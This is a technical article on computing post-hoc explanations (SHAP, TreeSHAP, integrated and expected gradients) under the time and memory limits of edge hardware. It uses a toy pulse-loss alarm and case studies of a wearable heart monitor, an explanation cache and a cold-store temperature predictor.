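# Real-time explanations on edge hardware: SHAP, counterfactuals and surrogate models for safety-critical decisions

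## What an explanation must do before an action is taken

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain a model's output to people. Much of the field works on post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure computes for a prediction after the model has been trained. On a server, this can take seconds or minutes without much harm. Edge hardware, meaning computers at or near the sensor, has less memory, less speed and often a small battery. It also runs models whose outputs lead straight to an action, such as a medical alarm, a blocked network connection or a steering command. An explanation can inform such an action only if it arrives beforehand and somebody has time to understand it.

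### One alarm and its deadline

Google's Pixel Watch 3 can detect that its wearer has lost their pulse and then call emergency services, using an algorithm that runs entirely on the watch. *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (Shah and Sunshine, 2025) describes three checks that a reading must pass. The watch shines green light into the skin and measures the light scattered back, which rises and falls with the pulse. A reading passes the first check if this signal's pulsing drops suddenly and sharply while the motion sensor shows stillness. A machine-learning model then computes the probability that the pulse has stopped. Finally, the watch uses extra lights and light sensors to search for a weak pulse that the green light may have missed.

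Google designed these gates to finish in under a minute. The watch then vibrates and displays a notice that it is checking for a pulse, with a button marked "I'm OK". The wearer can cancel the alarm with a tap or a deliberate arm movement. If the wearer does neither, the watch plays a sound and starts a countdown, and after 35 seconds without a response it tries to place the call.

A conscious wearer needs to know little more than how to cancel the alarm. If the alarm is correct, the wearer will be unconscious and won't read anything. The information matters more to the call-taker, who receives an automated message with the location and the fact that a wearable detected a suspected loss of pulse. A post-hoc explanation would add which signals drove the score and what would have kept it below the threshold.

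Every step draws on the same allowance of time:

> prediction time + explanation time + reading time + time to act ≤ deadline

Prediction time includes more than the time the model takes to run. Oloko-Oba, Esenogho and Aruleba (2026), in *From Biosignals to Bedside*, use "decision latency" for the whole interval from a change in the body to a stable output, including the wait while sensor data accumulate. They also define "real time" by whether the output comes soon enough for the intended action, so the limit in milliseconds depends on the action. *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems* (2026) gives each device in its formal model a maximum wait for an explanation, which covers the time until the explanation is delivered but not the time needed to read it.

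In cardiac arrest, the chance of survival falls steadily with delay, by 7–10% for every minute without resuscitation according to Shah and Sunshine. In *Effect of a grace period on false alarm rates*, Hup, Bouchnaf and colleagues (2026) assumed a fall of 6% a minute and estimated that every ten seconds spent waiting for a wearer to cancel an alarm lowers survival by about 1%. They also had 25 people wear a programmable watch for a day and cancel alarms that came at unannounced times. The median response took 2.88 seconds, and they estimated from a fitted model that 98.3% of vibrating alarms are cancelled within ten seconds. They therefore recommend a wait of 10–20 seconds instead of Google's 35.

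Those figures are probably optimistic, since the participants were awake, expected alarms, had nothing to read, and could earn a bonus for being fastest. If a person reads four words a second, a twenty-word explanation adds five seconds, while a small model on a chip may run in twenty milliseconds. With a human in the loop, reading can easily take longer than any other step.

The person reading an explanation has more responsibility when the device is a wearable defibrillator, a vest that monitors the heart and delivers a shock if it detects a lethal rhythm, unless the patient presses a button to withhold it. *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* (Dang, Lacour and colleagues, 2024) followed 134 patients, who had 25 seconds to respond for ventricular fibrillation and, in most cases, 60 for ventricular tachycardia. The vest produced 3,019 false alarms in 78 of them, nearly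 all from signal artefacts, and patients ended 61% of these alarms by hand. One patient stopped wearing the vest because of frequent artefact alarms and then died of sudden cardiac death. A display that pointed to a loose electrode might help, but the patient would have to read it, believe it and act on it within those 25 seconds.

Other actions must happen before anyone could read an explanation. *MadgwickFall-Net* is a 2026 design for a waist-worn sensor that detects a fall before impact, so that an airbag can inflate. Its median warning was 390 milliseconds, of which an airbag needs about 200. In a simulated benchmark of three microcontroller boards, one run of the network took 19–26 milliseconds. People take far longer to respond. In the experiment by Hup and colleagues, the median response time was 2.76 seconds even for the type of alarm people responded to fastest, seven times the length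 of the warning. The scoping review *Fall detection and pre-impact prediction technologies in older adults* gives a usual warning range of roughly 100–600 milliseconds, mostly from simulated falls, so even the longer warnings in that range would be too short. An explanation therefore cannot help anyone decide whether to release the airbag, though it can help an investigator or an engineer afterwards.

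### Four explanations of the same prediction

A toy version of the watch's alarm is enough to show the main kinds of explanation. Let the model have three inputs, each 0 or 1: *drop* (the pulse signal has collapsed), *still* (the wrist is not moving) and *no weak pulse* (the extra lights find nothing). Let its score be

> score = 4 + 12 × drop + 30 × drop × still + 48 × drop × still × no weak pulse

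and let the alarm sound above 50. The formula is invented, and far simpler than Google's model. When all three inputs equal 1, the score is 94 and the alarm sounds.

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the prediction. For this alarm, one method, worked through below, gives 43 points to the drop, 31 to stillness and 16 to the missing weak pulse.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, if the wrist had moved, the score would have been 16 and no alarm would have sounded.

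A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates the original, either over all inputs or, as in the method LIME, near a single input. The rule "alarm if the pulse drops and the wrist is still" matches the toy model's decision on seven of the eight possible inputs, failing when the extra lights find a weak pulse. This proportion is one measure of the rule's fidelity, which is how well it matches the behaviour of the model it explains.

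A heatmap marks the regions of an image that most affected the prediction. On a plot of the watch's light signal, it might shade the seconds when the pulse disappears.

### The Shapley value by hand

The attributions of 43, 31 and 16 are Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley devised the measure in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its members, and SHAP is the family of methods that compute or estimate it for model predictions. A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which one can add the features. Write *v(S)* for the model's score when only the features in the set *S* are present, and *n* for the number of features. Then the value of feature *i* is

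> φ(i) = sum over every set S without i of: [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The second is what *i* adds at that point. With three features there are eight sets. For now, treat an absent feature as 0:

| Features present | Score v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 4 |
| drop | 16 |
| still | 4 |
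| no weak pulse | 4 |
| drop, still | 46 |
| drop, no weak pulse | 16 |
| still, no weak pulse | 4 |
| drop, still, no weak pulse | 94 |

The weights are 1/3 when no other feature is present, 1/6 when one is, and 1/3 when both are. Hence:

- drop: 1/3 × (16 − 4) + 1/6 × (46 − 4) + 1/6 × (16 − 4) + 1/3 × (94 − 4) = 4 + 7 + 2 + 30 = 43
- still: 1/3 × (4 − 4) + 1/6 × (46 − 16) + 1/6 × (4 − 4) + 1/3 × (94 − 16) = 0 + 5 + 0 + 26 = 31
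- no weak pulse: 1/3 × (4 − 4) + 1/6 × (16 − 16) + 1/6 × (4 − 4) + 1/3 × (94 − 46) = 0 + 0 + 0 + 16 = 16

The three values sum to 90, exactly the gap between the score with every feature and the score with none. The values sum to this gap for any model.

SHAP values depend on what stands in for absent features. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap from background data, a set of reference examples. The zeros used above amount to a single reference, someone awake and moving with a normal pulse. If the reference is instead a healthy sleeper, whose wrist is also still, stillness no longer distinguishes the alarm from the reference. Its Shapley value falls from 31 to 0, while the value for the drop rises to 66 and that for the pulse feature to 24, even though the model and the alarm are unchanged. In practice, *v(S)* is an average over many background examples. An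 even mix of these two people gives 54.5 for the drop, 15.5 for stillness and 20 for the pulse feature. The values in a SHAP chart are therefore relative to background data that the chart seldom shows.

The computing time grows with the number of feature sets. Each feature is either in or out, so *n* features make 2ⁿ sets, and each set needs at least one run of the model per background example. The fastest board in the *MadgwickFall-Net* benchmark takes 18.7 milliseconds per run, so with one background example, ten features would take 19 seconds and twenty would take nearly five and a half hours. Special algorithms give exact values quickly for some models, such as decision trees, but in general one has to estimate them.

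The simplest estimate draws random orders of the features and averages what each feature adds. For example, *no weak pulse* adds 48 points in the two orders where it comes last and nothing in the other four. The average is 16 and the standard deviation about 22.6, so the typical error after *m* random orders is 22.6 divided by the square root of *m*. That is 2.3 points after 100 orders, 1.1 after 400 and 0.23 after 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as much computing, and one more decimal place takes a hundred times as much. KernelSHAP, a widely used estimator, samples sets of features and fits a regression to them, and its error also shrinks with the square root of the number of samples.

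### What the hardware allows

How much of this a device can do depends on its class. *Tiny Machine Learning and On-Device Inference* (Heydari and Mahmoud, 2025) gives the microcontroller figures below. *Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Hardware* (Saha, Sandha and Srivastava, 2022) gives the memory, storage and power figures for the phone and the server chip, though current server chips hold far more. The single-board computer is a Raspberry Pi 5, and its figures and the remaining clock speeds are approximate.

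| Class | Working memory | Storage | Clock speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | 128–512 KB | under 1 MB | 100–480 MHz | 0.025–0.3 W |
| Phone processor | 4 GB | 64 GB | 2–3 GHz | 8 W |
| Single-board computer | up to 16 GB | memory card or drive | 2.4 GHz | 3–12 W |
| Server graphics chip | 16 GB | terabytes | 1–2 GHz | 250 W |

A local server in a hospital or factory may contain a chip of the last kind and still count as edge hardware because it is near the sensor.

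The big drop in memory is between phones and microcontrollers. *Tiny Machine Learning* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of the STM32F746, a common microcontroller with 320 KB of working memory, 1 MB of storage and a 216 MHz clock. An iPhone 11, with 4 GB, has more than 12,000 times as much working memory. Each input to *MadgwickFall-Net* consists of 1,044 numbers, or about 4 KB at ordinary precision, so a hundred background examples alone would take about 418 KB. That is more than the chip's working memory, and storing them would use up much of the space that the model also needs.

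Heydari and Mahmoud report that predictions take 0.18–300 milliseconds on the device and 10–500 milliseconds in the cloud, so the cloud is not always slower. In a safety-critical setting, the stronger objection to the cloud is that the connection may fail at the moment of the alarm.

### On time, accurate, understood

An explanation on edge hardware must therefore be on time, accurate and understandable to the people who use it. It is on time if it satisfies the inequality, with reading time included wherever a person is supposed to read it. A sampled Shapley value is accurate if its approximation error, the difference between the sampled value and the exact one, is small, and a surrogate is accurate if it has high fidelity to the model.

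An explanation can pass one test and still fail the next. A reader shown the exact values 43, 31 and 16 might be asked whether the alarm would still have sounded if the extra lights had found a weak pulse. The natural reply is to subtract 16 from 94, get 78, and answer yes. The explanation has no approximation error and the arithmetic is right, but the true score is 46, so the alarm would stay silent.

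*Rules or Weights?* (2026) tests understanding directly in two ways. In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output from the inputs and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, they look for the smallest change to one input that would alter the output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tests how an explanation's accuracy affects understanding. Its participants learned to predict a classifier's output from heatmaps over time-series plots, and the heatmaps overlapped the decisive region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. A harder test, and the one most relevant to safety, is whether people notice and correct the model's errors.

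Asking people whether an explanation was clear is much easier than testing whether it improves their decisions, but it doesn't measure the same thing. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people chose the best age at which to claim US Social Security benefits. After each practice decision, a third of them received a useful explanation, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later to raise the monthly payments. Another third received an empty one, such as that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The rest received none. In a later test without help, the average error was 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. Yet the two groups that received explanations reported statistically equivalent satisfaction with the AI agent.

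The result is limited because researchers wrote the explanations by hand and the participants were lay people. Useful explanations also had a clear advantage over none in the bonuses people earned, but not in the error itself (p = 0.07). People who performed better gave the explanations more credit for helping them, so the ratings were not pure noise, but ratings of the agent did not distinguish explanations with content from those without. An earlier chess experiment by the same researchers, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), compared "This move is the most advantageous" with "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", and the second kind again led to better test scores.

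SHAP has also led users to overestimate their understanding. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) showed a SHAP-based display to 40 non-technical users in moderated sessions and 107 online. Participants became less confident in their understanding once the researchers examined it.

Such tests remain rare, though estimates vary. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched 18,254 papers and found 128 with a human evaluation, or 0.7%. It closely examined only papers that mentioned human studies, so the true share is likely somewhat higher. *Position* (2026) found user studies in 11% of the explainability papers it surveyed, but it excluded human–computer interaction venues, where such studies are more common. In the same survey, 56% of papers claimed to test faithfulness to the model, so it is far easier to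 find evidence that an explanation is accurate than that people understand it.

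## A heart monitor that predicts on its chip and explains in the cloud

CLARITY-AI 2.0 is a research prototype for wearable heart monitors. It flags abnormal heartbeats and writes a short reason for each one. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026) describe it as small enough for a cheap microcontroller and clear enough for cardiologists. They have some evidence for each claim, but the two sets of evidence concern different parts of the system, which run in different places.

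### From heartbeat to written report

The input is an electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity. Software filters out noise, finds the R peak, the tall spike in each beat, and extracts 256 samples around it. It then computes 40 features. Six summarise the voltage statistically. Thirteen are measurements a cardiologist might also take, such as the width of the QRS complex, which is the sharp deflection around the R peak produced when the heart's lower chambers activate. Twelve describe the signal's energy and disorder in different frequency bands, and nine describe how the spacing between beats varies.

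An ensemble of decision trees classifies each beat. A decision tree is a flow chart of threshold tests, such as whether the QRS complex lasts longer than 120 milliseconds, and every path ends in a leaf that holds a number. LightGBM, a widely used software library, builds the trees one after another so that each reduces the errors left by the earlier ones. A beat reaches one leaf in each tree, and the model's score is the sum of the numbers in those leaves. The tuned model has 1,450 trees, each with up to 38 leaves and up to 11 tests on a path. The model was tested on the MIT-BIH database, which holds about 110,000 beats from 47 patients. It found 92.5% of the abnormal beats, and 93.1% of the beats it flagged were abnormal.

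To explain a prediction, a server computes SHAP values for the 40 features and selects the three to five largest. It puts them into a prompt for a large language model, along with the measured values, the predicted label and the classifier's confidence. The prompt sets the structure of the report and forbids diagnoses that the evidence does not support.

In one published example, the classifier labelled a beat an anomaly with 92% confidence, mainly because of a QRS complex lasting 162 milliseconds and an inverted T wave, the wave that follows as the chambers recover. The language model described these as strong indicators of a premature ventricular contraction, an early beat that starts in the lower chambers. This diagnosis may well be right, but it is more specific than the classifier's label, and Khalid and colleagues note that a wide QRS complex can also point to a bundle branch block,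 a fault in the heart's electrical pathways. A reader could easily mistake the language model's inference for the classifier's finding.

### What the benchmark timed

Khalid and colleagues ran the classifier on an ESP32, a low-cost microcontroller with 520 KB of working memory. One prediction took 8.1 milliseconds and 95 microjoules. The model occupied 350 KB of storage and used at most 120 KB of working memory.

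In their methods section, however, the device extracts the 40 features and sends them to a cloud server, which runs the classifier, SHAP and the language model. The benchmark therefore timed a step that this design runs in the cloud. Its 8.1 milliseconds exclude wireless transmission and preprocessing, including the feature extraction that the design assigns to the chip.

The two accounts are compatible if the chip makes its own prediction and the server repeats that prediction to explain it. Both copies of the model must then agree. If the chip holds a compressed copy with rounded thresholds, the server may explain a score that the chip never produced.

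The 8.1 milliseconds of on-chip inference is a small part of the wait for a prediction. One of the 40 features is the interval to the next R peak, which ranks second in overall influence on the model. The device can't compute it until the next beat arrives, one second later at 60 beats a minute.

Some of the other benchmark figures are hard to reconcile. Using 95 microjoules in 8.1 milliseconds implies a power of about 12 milliwatts, less than half the lowest figure in the range given earlier for microcontrollers. The comparison neural network reportedly took 95.2 milliseconds on the same ESP32, yet it needed 1.1 MB of working memory, twice what the chip has. Extra memory on the board could explain how the network ran, but not the low power figure.

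The 350 KB figure is easier to check. A tree with 38 leaves has 37 tests, so 1,450 full-sized trees have 108,750 nodes, and 350 KB allows about 3.3 bytes per node. A plain layout would use four bytes for each threshold and leaf value, plus three bytes per test for the feature number and the positions of the two branches, or about 600 KB in total. Using two bytes for each threshold and leaf value, and storing the position of only one branch, reduces the total to about 325 KB.

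So 350 KB is plausible for a tightly packed model. Herrmann, Stenkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Boosted Trees on a Diet*, achieved much greater compression, matching the performance of LightGBM models at a quarter to a sixteenth of the size by training trees to reuse the same features and thresholds and storing the shared values once. But Khalid and colleagues describe the deployed model only as the final trained LightGBM model, and they also report results for sorting beats into five classes. LightGBM grows a separate set of trees for each class, so a five-class model would have 7,250 trees and about two-thirds of a byte per node. That is too little to be believable, so the 350 KB must belong to a model that only separates normal from abnormal beats.

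### How TreeSHAP works

For tree ensembles there is a fast way to compute Shapley values exactly, called TreeSHAP, which first appeared in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017). The invented lost-pulse alarm from the previous section is itself a small tree, which makes it a convenient example. The tree tests *drop*, then *still*, then *no weak pulse*, and it has four leaves:

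- no drop: 4
- drop, but not still: 16
- drop and still, but a weak pulse found: 46
- drop and still, with no weak pulse: 94

TreeSHAP first needs a rule for absent features. The usual version uses the number of training examples that took each branch, which is stored in the tree. The calculation follows the input's branch if the tested feature is present, and averages both branches, weighted by those counts, if it is absent. Suppose the training examples split evenly at every test. With only *drop* present, the score is then 43, the average of 16 and 70, where 70 is itself the average of 46 and 94.

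TreeSHAP goes through the leaves instead of repeating this for every set of features, because 40 features have 2⁴⁰ sets. It finds the value of *no weak pulse* for the alarm with all three inputs equal to 1 as follows.

1. It starts at the root with a single empty set of features, which has weight 1.
2. At each test on the way down, it splits every set into a version with the new feature and a version without it. The version with the feature keeps its weight if the input takes this branch and drops to zero if not. The version without it is multiplied by the share of training examples that took the branch, here one half.
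3. It adds up the weights of all sets of the same size. After *drop* and *still*, the totals are 1/4 for the empty set, 1 for the two sets with one feature, and 1 for the set with both.
4. At a leaf, it considers each feature on the path in turn, removes that feature from the totals, and applies the Shapley weights to what remains. For *no weak pulse* this gives 1/3 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 1 + 1/3 × 1 = 7/12.
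5. It multiplies the result by the leaf's value and by the difference that the feature makes to reaching the leaf. For the leaf worth 94, the last branch counts fully when the feature is present and half when it is absent, so the contribution is 94 × (1 − 1/2) × 7/12 = 27.4. For the leaf worth 46, the input goes the other way, so the contribution is 46 × (0 − 1/2) × 7/12 = −13.4.

The other two leaves don't involve this feature, so its Shapley value is 27.4 − 13.4 = 14. The same steps give 31.25 for *drop* and 25.25 for *still*. The three sum to 70.5, the gap between 94 and the tree's average output of 23.5.

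Grouping sets by size loses no accuracy, because the Shapley formula gives all sets of the same size the same weight. Adding trees together loses none either, because the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values. The result is therefore exact, but only for the chosen treatment of absent features. A second version fills in absent features from background data, as in the previous section. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the two versions give different values whenever features are correlated. ECG features often are. For example, a beat with a large peak-to-peak voltage will usually have a large standard deviation too. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) points out that the version based on training counts can even give different values for two trees that always produce the same output.

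The fourth step determines the number of operations. A leaf can have as many features on its path as the tree is deep, and removing each one takes up to that many operations, so the total is on the order of trees × leaves × depth². *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives the corresponding figure for going through every set of features as trees × leaves × features × 2^features.

### What an explanation would cost on the chip

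The table applies these formulas to the heart monitor, so its figures are calculated, not measured. The first two rows are multiples of the measured 8.1 milliseconds per prediction and assume one background example. The third assumes 10–50 clock cycles per step at the ESP32's top speed of 240 MHz.

| Method | Work for one heartbeat | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Every set of 40 features | 2⁴⁰ predictions | about 280 years |
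| Sampling sets of features | 1,000 predictions | about 8 seconds |
| TreeSHAP | up to 6.7 million steps | 0.3–1.4 seconds |

The TreeSHAP estimate is probably too high, because it places all 38 leaves at depth 11, and no tree can have that shape. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) gives the working memory as on the order of depth² plus the number of features, or a few kilobytes here. Storage would grow more, because TreeSHAP needs the training counts and a model exported only for prediction does not. Storing them at two bytes per test would add about 107 KB.

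There seems to be no published measurement of TreeSHAP on a microcontroller. The nearest available figures come from *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026), which reports tests on a ten-core laptop with detectors of network attacks. Explaining 5,000 decisions by an XGBoost detector with 300 trees of depth 8 took 1.471 seconds, or 0.29 milliseconds per explanation. This detector's worst-case step count is about 4.9 million, not far from the heart monitor's. A chip a thousand times slower than the laptop would need about 0.3 seconds per explanation, in line with the estimate above.

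Tolay also timed a random forest of 150 trees, which took 700.759 seconds in total, or 140 milliseconds per explanation. Its trees could reach depth 20, and its file was 25 times as large. On the same hypothetical chip, each explanation would take more than two minutes. The two detectors were about equally accurate, so a designer who compared only their predictions would not notice the difference in explanation time.

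An older shortcut, known as Saabas values, needs less computation. It follows only the path that the input takes and credits each feature with the change in average output at its test. For the heart monitor, this would add at most 16,000 steps to a prediction. In the toy tree, the average output goes from 23.5 to 43, 70 and 94 along the path, so the shortcut gives 19.5 to *drop*, 27 to *still* and 24 to *no weak pulse*. The exact values are 31.25, 25.25 and 14, so the shortcut ranks the most important feature last. *Explainable AI for Trees* reports that the shortcut generally gives too little credit to features near the root. This matters here because the language model receives only the top few features.

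Other variants compute exact values with less work, but on a small chip, memory can rule some of them out. According to *Linear TreeShap* (2022), the second version of FastTreeSHAP removes one factor of depth from the running time but stores a table that doubles in size with each extra level. At depth 11, the table for a single tree would have about 78,000 entries, or 311 KB at four bytes per entry. Linear TreeSHAP, which the same paper introduces, is about as fast and uses little memory, but Wettenstein and colleagues report that it suffers from rounding errors.

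Their own method uses a different formula for the Shapley value. It takes the average effect of adding a feature when every other feature is present with probability *p*, then averages that effect over all *p* from 0 to 1. For *no weak pulse* in the toy tree, the effect is 24 × ((1 + *p*)/2)², which rises from 6 to 24 and averages 14, as before. A standard numerical integration technique computes this average from a few well-chosen values of *p*. Eight values give an exact result, apart from rounding, if no path tests more than 16 different features.

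On a server processor, this was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as ordinary TreeSHAP, with a median of 3.84. For the four models with trees of depth 6, it was at most 2.26 times as fast. Part of the speedup also comes from instructions that handle four numbers at once, which the basic ESP32 lacks, so a microcontroller would probably gain less. For the version with background data, *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) and *WOODELF-HD* (2026) present algorithms that work best on large datasets, so they would help a server more than a monitor that has one beat to explain.

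If the estimates are roughly right, the chip could calculate Shapley values for an occasional flagged beat within a second or so, but it would struggle to explain every beat. The heart monitor needs the cloud for the language model, which doesn't fit on the chip. A device could instead insert the top features into fixed phrases, such as "QRS complex wide, 162 ms", which would be less fluent but would still work without a connection.

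### Twelve cardiologists read the reports

Khalid and colleagues showed 12 practising cardiologists reports on normal and abnormal beats, in random order, and asked how much they agreed with five statements.

| Statement | Agreed, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| The explanation of a normal beat is plausible | 11 |
| The explanation of an abnormal beat is clear | 10 |
| The report increases trust in the prediction | 11 |
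| The report provides new clinical insights | 7 |
| I would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid | 9 |

With so few people, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 61.5% to 99.8% for increased trust and from 42.8% to 94.5% for comfort with using the system.

The bigger limitation is that the survey recorded only the cardiologists' opinions of the reports. They did not diagnose beats with and without the explanations, so nobody knows whether the reports made them more accurate or faster. The survey also did not compare the reports with an empty explanation, which left people as satisfied as a useful one did in the Social Security experiment described earlier. It did not separate the SHAP values from the language model's prose either, and fluent medical writing may account for much of the approval.

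The result on trust is also hard to interpret. About 7% of the beats that the classifier flags are normal, and a good explanation should lower a cardiologist's trust in those cases. Both published example reports accompany correct predictions, and the survey did not measure whether readers could spot a wrong one. Khalid and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed perceived clarity, trust and usefulness, and they call for larger prospective studies. The survey is weak evidence compared with some existing tests of clinicians' understanding.

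### Reusing an earlier explanation

A nearby server can compute the explanations instead of the chip or the cloud, and it can avoid repeating work. One way to reduce the computing is to explain fewer predictions. Tolay tested rules for choosing which of an attack detector's decisions to explain, and estimated that they would save 28–32% of the computing while still explaining about 90% of the missed attacks. The test set had equal numbers of attacks and harmless connections, and the savings were much smaller when most connections were attacks. A heart monitor that explained only flagged beats would save far more, but it would leave every missed arrhythmia unexplained.

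The other way is to store explanations and reuse them for similar inputs. *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems* describes a service that does this and tests it with 150 factory devices, 80 vehicles and the vital signs of 200 patients. The devices were small computers such as the Raspberry Pi 4B. In each scenario, they shared five local servers with graphics chips, and each cache held 1,000 explanations.

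When a request arrives, the server turns the input into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar inputs lie close together, and looks for the nearest stored examples. It reuses a stored explanation on four conditions:

- The distance between the two embeddings is below a threshold, which was 0.12–0.18 in the experiments.
- The model makes the same prediction for both inputs.
- The explanation belongs to the current version of the model, or passes a verification test.
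- The fidelity recorded with the explanation meets the minimum that the request specifies.

The verification test makes 15 slightly altered copies of the new input and compares the model's outputs for them with those the stored explanation predicts. This takes much less compute than a full LIME or SHAP explanation, which needs more than 1,000 model calls. The test caught 95.5% of the explanations that had become invalid after a model update.

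In the published algorithm, though, the test runs only if the model has changed. Otherwise, the server uses the fidelity recorded for the old input, although the paper's formal conditions require the explanation to be accurate for the new one. For example, the toy alarm could receive two readings that both show a drop and a weak pulse, the first with a still wrist and the second with a moving one. Their scores are 46 and 16, so neither sets off the alarm. Measured from the all-zero reference, the first reading's explanation gives 27 points to the drop and 15 to stillness. If the server classed the readings as similar enough to reuse that explanation, the second reading's explanation would credit stillness even though the wrist was moving.

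Tree ensembles are especially prone to this because their outputs jump at thresholds. Two heartbeats with QRS complexes of 119 and 121 milliseconds are almost identical inputs, but may fall on opposite sides of many of the trees' thresholds.

In the experiments, the cache held a reusable explanation for 72% of requests. The average wait was 42 milliseconds, compared with 68 for local servers without a cache, 95 for the cloud and 127 for explanations computed on the devices. The explanations' predictions differed from the model's outputs by 0.077 on average, 40% more than the 0.055 for fresh explanations from the cloud. Fidelity, defined as one minus this gap, was 0.923, compared with 0.945 for the cloud.

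It is unclear how much of that loss comes from reusing cached explanations. When the researchers switched off only the cache, fidelity was 0.918, slightly lower than with it on. The system also chooses between explanation methods to save time, and that choice may explain the loss. An average over thousands of requests can also hide a few explanations that are badly wrong for their inputs.

An average response time also doesn't show how often a system will miss a deadline. The paper gives 5–10 milliseconds for a lookup in the local cache. If every successful lookup were that fast, the remaining 28% of requests would have to average about 125–140 milliseconds to produce the overall average of 42. A rare arrhythmia is more likely than a normal beat to be among these slower requests, because they come from inputs unlike anything in the cache.

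A tenth of a second makes little difference to a cardiologist reading a report. But the paper rules out real-time control loops and warns that devices with less than 1 GB of memory may struggle to run the cache software. The ESP32 has about one two-thousandth of that, so a monitor built on it would need a phone or bedside gateway to make requests for it, and a working connection to that device.

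## Explaining alarms in a cold store, an IoT firewall and a radio network

A Raspberry Pi or a server beside an antenna can run the model and the explanation method and store the background data on one machine, whereas the heart monitor had to leave some of these parts in the cloud. Whether an explanation arrives in time then depends mostly on the job's deadline. An explanation can take minutes in a cold store, but a firewall has to act while an attack is still under way, and a controller in a 5G radio network has 10–100 milliseconds.

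### Five minutes in a cold store

Apples in South African cold rooms should stay between −0.5 and 1 °C. Taguta, Nturambirwe and Nyirenda (2026), in *Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning*, describe a system that predicts a cold room's temperature at the next reading, about five minutes ahead. If it predicts a temperature outside that range, which they call a temperature break, it also explains the prediction. They ran the system from 25 May to 18 June 2026 in an experimental room in Stellenbosch that held 54 crates of apples. On 8 June they moved half the crates and the sensors to another room, where they deliberately disturbed the temperature.

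One sensor measures temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide and light, and a second measures vibration. Both report every five minutes over a low-power radio link. A gateway passes their readings to a Raspberry Pi 4B with 4 GB of memory, which does everything else. The model is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. Its inputs include earlier readings, rolling statistics and terms that combine temperature with humidity.

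Taguta and colleagues timed the system on the Pi during live operation, over 5,619 prediction cycles. A prediction was ready 555 milliseconds after the reading reached the network server, a program on the same Pi. Running the model took 228 milliseconds of that, and passing messages between programs took nearly half. An explanation added about 195 milliseconds, for a total of roughly 750. This excludes the radio link, because the clocks on the gateway and the Pi disagreed. The total is 0.25% of the 300 seconds between readings, so a store manager would have most of that time to read the explanation and act.

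### Integrated gradients and expected gradients

The explanations come from GradientExplainer, the part of the SHAP software library that handles neural networks. It uses gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Neural-network software can compute the gradients for all inputs in one backward pass through the network, because training requires the same calculation. This takes much less computation than running the model on every set of features.

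The gradient at the input itself can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output isn't 0. Their method, integrated gradients, therefore averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input *r* to the actual input *x*:

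> attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ at the points r + α(x − r), for α from 0 to 1

The attributions always sum to the difference between the model's output at *x* and its output at *r*.

The invented lost-pulse alarm can illustrate this because its formula also accepts values between 0 and 1. The reference is all zeros, which represents a person who is awake and moving. At a fraction α of the way from the reference to the alarm, all three inputs equal α, and the gradient for the drop is 12 + 30α + 48α². Its average along this path is 12 + 15 + 16 = 43. The same calculation gives 31 for stillness and 16 for the missing weak pulse, so all three results equal the earlier Shapley values.

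Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, whose reference values are both 0 and whose actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the reference to the actual values. The Shapley values give each input half the credit.

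A single reference causes another problem. A feature that happens to equal its reference value gets no credit, because xᵢ − rᵢ is zero. With a reference of 0 °C, a temperature reading of 0 °C could never matter. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced expected gradients, which uses many references. GradientExplainer follows this method:

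1. Draw one record at random from the background data. The cold store has 100 of them, which Taguta and colleagues sampled from an earlier dataset.
2. Draw a random α between 0 and 1, and move that fraction of the way from the record to the actual input.
3. Compute the gradient for every feature at that point.
4. Multiply each gradient by the difference between the feature's actual value and its value in the record.
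5. Repeat, and average the results.

In the toy alarm, suppose the first draw is the awake person with α = 0.5. The gradients are then 39, 27 and 12, which sum to 78 instead of 90, so one draw is not enough. With an even mix of the awake person and the healthy sleeper, the average converges to 54.5, 15.5 and 20, which again match the Shapley values. The first two attributions have a standard deviation of about 22 across draws. After 200 draws, the default according to SHAP's documentation, the typical error is about 1.6 points. This hardly matters for the drop, but it is a tenth of the value for stillness.

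Taguta and colleagues don't state how many draws they used. Two hundred gradients could take less time than one prediction because the library processes them in batches of 50 by default. They also attribute most of the time for predictions and explanations to software overhead and little to arithmetic.

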